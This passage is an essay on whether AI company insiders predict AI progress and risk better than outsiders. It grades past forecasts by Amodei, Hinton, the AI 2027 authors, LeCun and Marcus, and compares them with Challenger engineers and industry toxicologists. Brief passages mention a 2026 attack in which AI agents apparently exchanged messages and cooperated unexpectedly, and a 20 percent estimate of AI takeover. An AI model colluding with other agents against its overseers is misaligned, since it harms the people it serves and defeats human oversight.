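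He thinks information about safety work is the most valuable. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, what goes wrong and how the company responds. For example, very little is public about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also judge how trustworthy their colleagues are and how they might act under pressure. Some employees Buck knows have moderately changed their views on the risk because of what they learned inside, while others say it made little difference.

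Early knowledge of what models can do comes next in Buck's ranking. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its o1 reasoning model secret for about ten months. He thinks delays this long have become rarer because competition forces companies to release models quickly.

He puts algorithms and model designs last, since most of what is known about the risk doesn't depend on such details. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and an outsider who had known them too could have predicted AI progress better.

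Insiders have also been surprised. ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished the people who built it, and DeepSeek's v3 model was much better than most staff at American AI companies had expected. Their private information about one company did not let them predict how the public would react or what a competitor was about to release.

The July attack shows how much the advantage can vary between employees of the same company. The OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, about ten weeks before the company described them publicly at a security conference on 5 August. That is close to Buck's figure of 2.5 months, though probably by coincidence. The leaders who handled the July outage had no such advantage. If they had been able to see 2.5 months ahead in late June, they would have known about the attack, its cause and the warnings their company had missed.

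Two and a half months is a fifth of the coming year but about 0.3 percent of the rest of the century. Time is only a rough measure of information, and a single discovery inside a company could change someone's view of the next 70 years. But if Buck is roughly right, an insider's head start is a much better reason to trust her forecasts about next year's models than her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

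### Why the advantage could grow

Buck expects competition to reduce insiders' advantage in the near term. Their advantage could then grow quickly if one company used AI to speed up its own research and moved well ahead of its rivals. A company confident in its lead would have less reason to release its best models, and its employees might stop gossiping with outsiders. Companies also increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the models underneath.

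A constant delay would matter more if progress sped up. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every four months. Someone whose information is 2.5 months old is judging systems about 65 percent as capable as the current ones. If ability doubled every month, those systems would be only about 18 percent as capable.

Laws that require disclosure could shorten the delay. California already requires AI companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally, but when progress is fast, a three-month-old report could describe a model the company has already replaced. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The July investigation showed that outsiders can do this work within weeks, but it happened only because OpenAI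 agreed to it.

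## Public predictions and warnings from inside AI companies

If people at AI companies can see a few months further ahead than others, their public predictions should be more accurate. Many of them have predicted what AI would do by a certain date, and some of those dates have passed. How those predictions turned out is only weak evidence of how well insiders judge the risk of catastrophe, since the predictions concern what AI can do and how fast people adopt it. Insiders have also issued warnings that nobody can grade yet. Weighing a warning means considering what the speaker could have known and stood to gain or lose by giving it.

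### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025, Amodei said of a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months", a period that ended on 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes software trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) relies instead on estimates from developers themselves at more than 400 companies. DX warns that these developers may be reporting how often they hand work to AI rather than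 how much code it produces.

His prediction was more accurate if he meant only Anthropic's code. A little over seven months after the talk, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated how much of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared code was written by AI. Anthropic has since published its own count.

| Code counted | How the figure was obtained | Share written by AI |
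|---|---|---|
| Python functions by American programmers on GitHub | Detection software; paper published in January 2026 | 29% |
| Code at companies, first quarter of 2026 | Developers' own estimates | 27.4% |
| Code at companies, second quarter of 2026 | Developers' own estimates | 51.9% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, October 2025 | An outsider's estimate, partly from talking to staff | About 50% |
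| Merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | The company's count | Over 80% |

Eight months after Amodei's deadline, Anthropic reported only "more than 80%" on the strictest measure. The company says this count is conservative because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the lines it does not credit to Claude. Its leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Amodei's prediction was too early, but a forecast of five years would have been much further off.

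A Redwood Research author interprets Amodei's forecast as giving about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and so about a 35 percent chance of failure, which is what happened. A doubter who had put the chance of failure at 80 percent would have given the actual outcome 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3 times, as much probability as Amodei did. The doubter's forecast would have been clearly better, but one such result is weak evidence about who will be right next time.

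Amodei's later statements are harder to excuse. In October he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". At a conference, another Anthropic employee put the companywide share at 90 percent, which Redwood Research's author considers plainly false. Both were describing their own company's current code, which inside access should make easy to describe accurately. The author trusts precise claims in system cards more than offhand remarks, because more people check them. He takes AI risk seriously himself, and puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 percent.

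### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists. According to the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he also allowed that it might take ten years, a period ending in November 2026. Probably few people had more technical familiarity with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Hinton had helped develop it, and he worked at Google as well as at a university.

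The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead risen by about 10 percent in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. He maintains that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

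That defence has some support. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet could already detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. But most of these models look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Reading images is also only about a third of the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. And as AI made scans faster and cheaper, doctors ordered more of them.

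The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict whether software would learn to read scans, but whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depended on what radiologists do, on insurers and on regulators. Gans and his co-authors studied the job for a book and listed five roles that would still need a person, such as choosing which images to take and overriding the software when a doctor has information it lacks. He admits to gloating about this, but says he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time.

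Following the advice would have worsened the existing US shortage of radiologists. American programmes offered 1,208 training places in 2025. Because training takes five years, admitting about a thousand fewer trainees each year from 2017 would have removed five graduating classes by 2026, or some 5,000 radiologists.

### AI 2027 and its authors' own grading

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true in full,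 so it is more useful to ask how fast the world is moving along the path it describes.

The authors graded the part that covers 2025 themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
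| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The score on the software test was 72 percent when they wrote, so it rose by 2.5 points rather than the 13 they had expected. The authors judge that measurable progress overall ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, averaged across categories. The average across individual predictions is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but the authors think these figures overstate the pace because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

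The choice between 65 and 84 percent changes the end date by seven months. The progress predicted for the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months at 65 percent of the pace, ending in December 2027, and 25 months at 84 percent, ending in May 2027. Even a single prediction can get two grades, depending on the baseline. On METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete, progress was 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had published with an error in it.

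They also found that most of their descriptive predictions were on track, though they admit that some were already true when they wrote them. People tend to be lenient when they grade themselves, but the authors published each prediction and its result, so a critic can recalculate the scores. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of them had to explain that the low grade for AI's effect on research speed came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point, not from slow progress since.

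The AI 2027 team's successes are hard to credit to inside access. Kokotajlo's reputation began with a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote before joining OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post highly but lists misses, such as a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, according to his and Kokotajlo's announcement. The team combined time inside a company with proven forecasting skill, so its results can't show which of the two helped.

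AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that members of the team came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. But the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and anyone who did badly had a reason to decline.

### What the sceptics predicted

In January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that language models would never learn from text alone that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He argued that no text spells this out, so even a distant successor, which he called "GPT-5000", would not know it. Models were answering such questions correctly by 2023, so he was wrong within about a year despite his research skill and inside access. His broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no date and remains open.

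Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was far better than its predecessors, though Marcus maintains that he was writing about reliability and that models still make things up. He did better with a more specific prediction, reproduced in *2025 in AI predictions*, that "no single system will solve more than 4" of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025. That very probably came true, but even this forecast is open to argument because the tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

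The same collection contains bolder forecasts that failed. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which the collection grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, but none did.

Epoch AI points out that someone may expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Even perfect forecasts of the scores wouldn't show whether such a person is right about how far off human-level AI is.

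### How the choice of examples decides the verdict

A writer can cite Musk, Hinton and Amodei's 90 percent prediction to argue that insiders exaggerate, or LeCun's claim about a table and Marcus's claim about a wall to argue that sceptics can't be trusted. Suppose insiders have made ten notable predictions, of which five came true. Of the 120 ways to choose three examples, ten include only successes and ten include only failures, so a writer could argue for or against insiders without saying anything false.

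In March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level, ASL-3, that year. Two months later, Anthropic applied the protections for that level to Claude Opus 4. His prediction appears to have been correct, although the company itself decided when to apply the protections and did so as a precaution. In the same talk, he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years, which can't be checked until 2027 at the earliest.

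Forecasters also choose which examples to cite. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A two-year error is small in a forecast for 2040, but it is four times the length of a six-month forecast.

Fame adds another selection effect, because people remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. If 200 people each make ten predictions with a 50% chance of being right, about two of them will get at least nine right by luck. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were much more detailed than that, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them. His later place in the top tenth of the AI Digest survey is better evidence of skill, because he was already well known when he entered.

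Researchers could avoid most of this by choosing which predictions to study before they look at results. For instance, they could include every claim with a date that the leaders of five companies made in interviews over three years. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor called for a systematic study of insiders' predictions. To be useful, such a study would also have to cover outsiders who answered the same questions at the same time.

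### Do a few hundred people see further?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He argued that these people had correctly predicted recent advances by trusting the trend lines, though others had called them crazy a few years earlier. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and later founded an investment firm that bets on AI progress.

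Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group of OpenAI colleagues were among the first to see how reliably models improved with more data and computing power. They measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that it would continue to models costing billions. But he also said that many people inside OpenAI did not share that view, and a university could have afforded experiments at those prices. The group's advantage came from taking the trend seriously, which not everyone with access to the company did. OpenAI published the results in 2020, after which anyone could extrapolate the trend.

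Aschenbrenner's argument may also be circular. If the people who "understand" are defined as those who expect AGI soon, their agreement is guaranteed. A fair test would select the group by other criteria, such as employer or years of experience, and then compare forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that outsiders should stop deferring to insiders, whose record of predictions they consider poor. Their main example is the self-driving car, which industry leaders promised for most of the 2010s. They accept that insiders know about unreleased models, but they put this advantage at a few months at most because several companies are close to the frontier. They consider that too little to matter much in a three-year forecast. Redwood Research later published a similar estimate of 2.5 months, even though its author worries far more about AI than they do.

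"Insider" needs care here, because an executive promising a product is not the same kind of witness as an engineer describing a test.

The older history supports them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work a man can do". In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 such predictions, drawn from a collection going back to 1950. More than a third, from experts and non-experts alike, placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The recent ones resembled those that had already failed.

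Forecasts that always put the date about 20 years away suggest that people were choosing dates near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them. Company leaders now mostly give dates that readers can check soon, and they have measured trends to extend, which earlier forecasters lacked.

### Letters, essays and a dissent

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hinton and Bengio endorsed. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how likely various harms are, but have only weak duties to share any of it with governments. They asked companies not to punish criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent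 experts.

The letter is good evidence that private information existed, but it could not include that information, so readers could not tell how alarming it was. Narayanan and Kapoor think such claims have been overstated. They write that when whistleblowers finally spoke, most turned out to be relying on the same speculation as everyone else. That objection may be a fair response to warnings about extinction, but it does not apply to the request for safe channels. The early signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the July 2026 attack are an example of private information that outsiders would have wanted.

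By 2026 the discussion had shifted from the right to speak to the speed of development. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) described this as urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than what the company wrote. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July.

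In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

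### Motives to exaggerate and motives to keep quiet

Critics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to impress investors and recruits. Nolan notes that Anthropic published its June warning while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Alarm can also lead to regulation that large companies can afford to comply with and small ones can't. In 2025, Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he warns about AI because he wants to control the industry (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

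In late 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter tested the suspicion that fear of extinction is good for business by looking at whether the heads of the largest technology companies were spreading it. Of those leaders, only Musk said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had gained more from AI than almost anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2016, Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book the newsletter cites, he had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

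This is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry promotes fear as a strategy. It is weaker evidence about the AI start-ups, whose interests differ. In its early years OpenAI needed to persuade donors and scarce researchers that its work was very important, while Microsoft needed to reassure corporate customers. The start-ups' founders may also have been sincere from the beginning, since people who fear a technology have a reason to try to build a safer version first. Both explanations predict the pattern the newsletter found, in which start-ups warned of danger and established companies dismissed the warnings.

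Changes over time are a little more informative. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, with a successful product to protect, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. A reader of the newsletter took this as a sign that Altman had used fear to raise money and stopped when it no longer brought in money. The newsletter's author thinks Altman believed what he wrote in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. Altman may also have changed his mind. On any of these accounts, his public statements followed his company's situation too closely for either to be a reliable measure of the danger.

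Ordinary employees have stronger reasons to keep quiet than to exaggerate. Their shares may lose value if regulators act, their next employer is likely to be a competitor that dislikes public criticism, and confidentiality agreements stop them from presenting their best evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. This removes one set of motives, but an independent institution still needs people inside the companies to tell it what the models can do.

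### When a warning counts against the speaker's interest

Lawyers call a claim that damages the person making it a statement against interest. Goldman's arithmetic for agreeing experts can show how much extra credit such a claim deserves. Suppose warning benefits insiders, so that 60 percent of those who believe in a danger would warn of it, and so would 40 percent of those who don't. A listener who starts at even odds that a particular insider believes in the danger should put the chance at 60 percent after hearing that insider's warning. If warning instead harms insiders, and only 20 percent of believers and 1 percent of the others would speak, the listener should put the chance at 0.20/0.21, or about 95 percent.

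In the second case, an employee's silence is also only weak evidence that she isn't worried. If 80 percent of worried employees and 99 percent of the others stay quiet, a listener who put the chance that she is worried at 50 percent should lower it to about 45 percent after hearing nothing from her.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but at 75, with his reputation secure, he was risking less than a young engineer would. After someone has left, the incentives can reverse, because attention, book contracts and donations may depend on a well-known critic staying worried. A person's willingness to give up money or a job is therefore better evidence about what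 they believed when they resigned than about anything they say five years later.

Each part of a company's statement needs the same test. A leading company gives up little by offering to slow down if every rival does, because it would keep its lead. It takes a bigger risk by admitting outside evaluators before anyone else does, since they may find something embarrassing. Anthropic made both commitments in 2026, and only the second is much evidence of sincerity. By the same standard, Zuckerberg's opposition to a common slowdown should count for less, because it suited a company trying to catch up. Meta's decision to delay its own model is more telling than his remarks, since a company needs a strong reason to postpone a product it wants to sell.

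### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton and Bengio worry about extinction from AI and LeCun does not, although the three shared a Turing Award and have similar technical standing. In a comment on his own article, The Obsolete Newsletter's author describes Hinton and Bengio as the two most-cited living researchers. He ranks Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who shares their concern, third in AI and LeCun fourth.

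Three of the four (Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever) are worried, but their views are far from independent. Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory after his own doctorate, and Bengio and LeCun were once colleagues. Their shared training makes the agreement among the three less informative and makes it more interesting that LeCun reached the opposite conclusion despite it. Their interests do not neatly explain who is worried either. Hinton and LeCun both spent about a decade at large technology companies, and LeCun has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, which gives him a stake in language models failing.

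Hinton and LeCun disagree mostly about questions outside the work that won the prize. Hinton doubts that people can stay in control of something more intelligent than themselves, and expects capable systems to seek power as a means to other goals. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will design the goals and safeguards of future systems, as they did with earlier machines. Experiments on image recognition could not have settled this disagreement. Knowledge of the risk arguments and of how companies behave under pressure is more directly relevant.

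In 2023 Hinton said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he now suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His command of neural networks had not changed in the short time between the two estimates, so a rule that weighted opinions by research skill would have given both equal weight.

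## Engineers, managers and outside judges of earlier technologies

Nobody can yet score Hinton's or LeCun's forecasts about extinction, but enough time has passed to check how well people judged the dangers of older technologies. These comparisons are less direct evidence than test scores or laboratory trials because they involve other technologies and professions. They can help separate the effect of being close to a technology from the effect of a person's position and employer.

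### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring seal had failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

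The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and collected estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

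The engineers and managers both worked inside the shuttle programme, so inside access alone can't explain the thousandfold gap between their estimates of its reliability. Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding. Or they might have believed their own figure, which would mean they barely communicated with their engineers.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68. A fairer test leaves out the Challenger accident and the flights before it, because Feynman gathered the estimates afterward, when engineers were already thinking about failure. In the 110 flights that followed, NASA lost one shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one in 110 flights was 67 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1 percent if it was 1 in 100,000.

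That is strong evidence against the managers' figure, but it doesn't show that the engineers had the number exactly right. Even a risk of 1 in 300 would have meant a 31 percent chance of a loss. NASA also redesigned the boosters after the accident, which should have made the later flights safer than the ones the engineers had in mind.

### What earlier flights could have taught

All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had returned safely, and officials treated this as evidence that the shuttle was safe. It was very weak evidence, because even at the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The successes favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by a factor of only about 1.3.

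The near-failures were more informative. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several earlier shuttle flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Even if the bridge stays up, it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

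NASA had also relaxed its rules when equipment did not meet them. The Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's main engines kept cracking, NASA began counting only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An outsider who knows nothing about turbines could notice such a change by comparing the rule before and after the blades began to crack.

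Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff resumed their tests without understanding why the agents were cooperating, a mistake like the one NASA made with the seals.

### Engineers who disagreed about the engines

A division into realistic engineers and unrealistic managers is too simple. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a mission to fail. The last column of the table shows the probability of 135 flights without such a failure under each estimate.

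| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of none in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 7–26% |

The engineers who built the engines put the risk of failure about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did. Closeness to the hardware evidently didn't make them cautious, perhaps because it was their product. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure, although one engine shut down early during a 1985 ascent and left the crew in a lower orbit than planned. So the independent engineer, who had the least stake in the engines, was probably too pessimistic. The shuttle's 135 flights are far too few to confirm the two lowest estimates, and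 engineers kept improving the engines.

Managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 for both the engines alone and the whole shuttle. Both estimates could be right only if nothing but the engines ever failed, which suggests that nobody had calculated them.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, based a realistic estimate on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets rather than on the shuttle's design. He found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. A figure of 1 in 50 seemed more reasonable for mature rockets, and special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed mission's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Many superforecasters apply Ullian's method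 to AI when they observe that no invention has yet caused human extinction. The method worked for the shuttle because its boosters closely resembled the rockets he had counted.

Feynman trusted one part of the shuttle programme much more than the rest. The group that wrote the flight software gave each finished version to a separate team, which looked for faults as a suspicious customer would. That team had found unexpected errors only about six times, and the programmers investigated the origin of each. Some managers wanted to cut this testing because it was expensive and rarely found anything, which is the same mistake as relying on the 24 safe flights.

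### Toxicologists in industry and universities

Engineers and managers do different jobs, so the shuttle case can't separate the influence of an employer from that of the work. Toxicologists are a closer comparison, because people with similar training work for chemical companies, universities and governments. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, compared how toxicologists and the public judge chemical risks. A shorter version, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, reports replies from 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. It describes an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists who worked for industry considered chemicals more benign than their colleagues elsewhere did.

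The clearest difference came on the statement that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic and colleagues later put the same statement to toxicologists in two other countries. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues report the American and Canadian results in *Intuitive Toxicology II* and the British ones in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). The table shows the share who agreed.

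| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, 1994 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, though the gap between them and university toxicologists shrank from 27 points to 16 in Canada and then 10 in Britain. The Canadian survey had 150 replies and the British one 312, so neither gap is large enough by itself to rule out chance.

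Responses to a more general statement in the surveys make the pattern look more like bias. The statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, with no mention of cancer. In Britain, 51.7 percent of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 36.9 percent of those in universities. When the statement specified evidence of cancer, agreement was 22 points lower in industry and about two points higher in universities. In Canada it was lower in both groups, but the drop was about twice as large in industry. Many industry toxicologists apparently trusted animal tests in general but not the results that would most damage a chemical company.

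Industry toxicologists may have had good technical reasons for their views. They had more experience of testing products, and 85.5 percent of all the British respondents thought animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some effects occur only at high doses. Someone who has run many animal studies might trust them on most matters and still doubt a positive result for cancer.

The groups also differed in other ways, including in their share of women, who made up 38 percent of the university respondents in Britain but only 23 percent of those in industry. Women tended to rate chemical risks higher than men did. But even if they had agreed with the cancer statement 20 percentage points more often than men, this imbalance would account for only three points of the ten-point gap. Slovic and colleagues conclude that employer makes a difference but that nobody has yet separated the causes.

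The surveys measure disagreement, so they can't show whether industry or university toxicologists were closer to the truth. The British and Canadian surveys gave respondents the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people in each country gave the same four answers as the majority of an American expert panel. When specialists interpret the same data so differently, the evidence leaves room for an employer's interests to influence their judgement, even if no one is dishonest.

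*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) describes a similar survey of nineteen senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole, but their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government and unlike those of toxicologists in universities. The sharpest division was between companies and universities, rather than between managers and their own engineers as at NASA.

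### The certainty trough

Both cases are about how much danger people saw, while the sociologist Donald MacKenzie was interested in how sure they were. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) proposes a curve that plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among the producers, who know how many assumptions their results depend on. It is lowest among people one step away, who are committed to the technology and use the results without having produced them. It rises again among people further out, who feel alienated from the technology or prefer a rival. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect, as seems natural, that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it are afraid.

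MacKenzie developed the idea while studying how American engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers could not test a missile under wartime conditions. Test missiles typically flew from California to the Marshall Islands, while a real attack on the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic. An engineer who worked on the estimates would have known that they assumed similar errors on both routes, but an officer who planned strikes could use the published figure without knowing this.

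The distant doubters included Barry Goldwater, who made the unreliability of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from an academic reading group, objects that MacKenzie's curve mixes distance from the technology with politics. Goldwater wanted more money for bombers, which competed with missiles, and this would explain his doubts even if he had known the guidance system well. The objection seems right to me, though it weakens the evidence for the far end of the curve more than for the near end. It also applies to AI, where some prominent critics of language models are developing alternatives to them.

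A later study of climate models casts doubt on the near end too. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. She also had trouble separating producers from users, because several groups in different places contribute to each model.

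*Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate models, quotes one of her examples. Meteorologists at an American research centre wanted to check the models and complained that the developers had a "fortress mentality". Their complaint is not proof, since they wanted more access, but most of them had trained in analysing observed weather, which is relevant to finding faults in the models. An AI company's outside evaluators may be in a similar position. They know less than the developers about how a model works but more about biology or computer security, and they have no reason to be fond of the model.

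### What the cases predict about people in AI

The three cases lead to different expectations about AI.

| Case | Hands-on researchers | Executives | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Mostly more worried than executives | Least worried | Close to the engineers, if they use a good historical record |
| Toxicologists | Less worried in companies than in universities | About as worried as company researchers, or less | The public is the most worried |
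| Certainty trough | Unsure | Sure | Doubtful |

The evidence about AI partly fits each of them. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who cite the trough, company researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much, as the toxicology surveys would suggest. But the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found no systematic differences between professions.

AI executives fit the pattern of earlier technologies least well. Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang have played down the danger as NASA's managers did, but Dario Amodei has warned of it for years while running a company that depends on AI. Some people joined or founded AI companies because they were afraid of AI, and few people join chemical companies for that kind of reason. A policymaker who raised every AI employee's risk estimate to correct for the bias found among industry toxicologists would therefore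 sometimes adjust it in the wrong direction.

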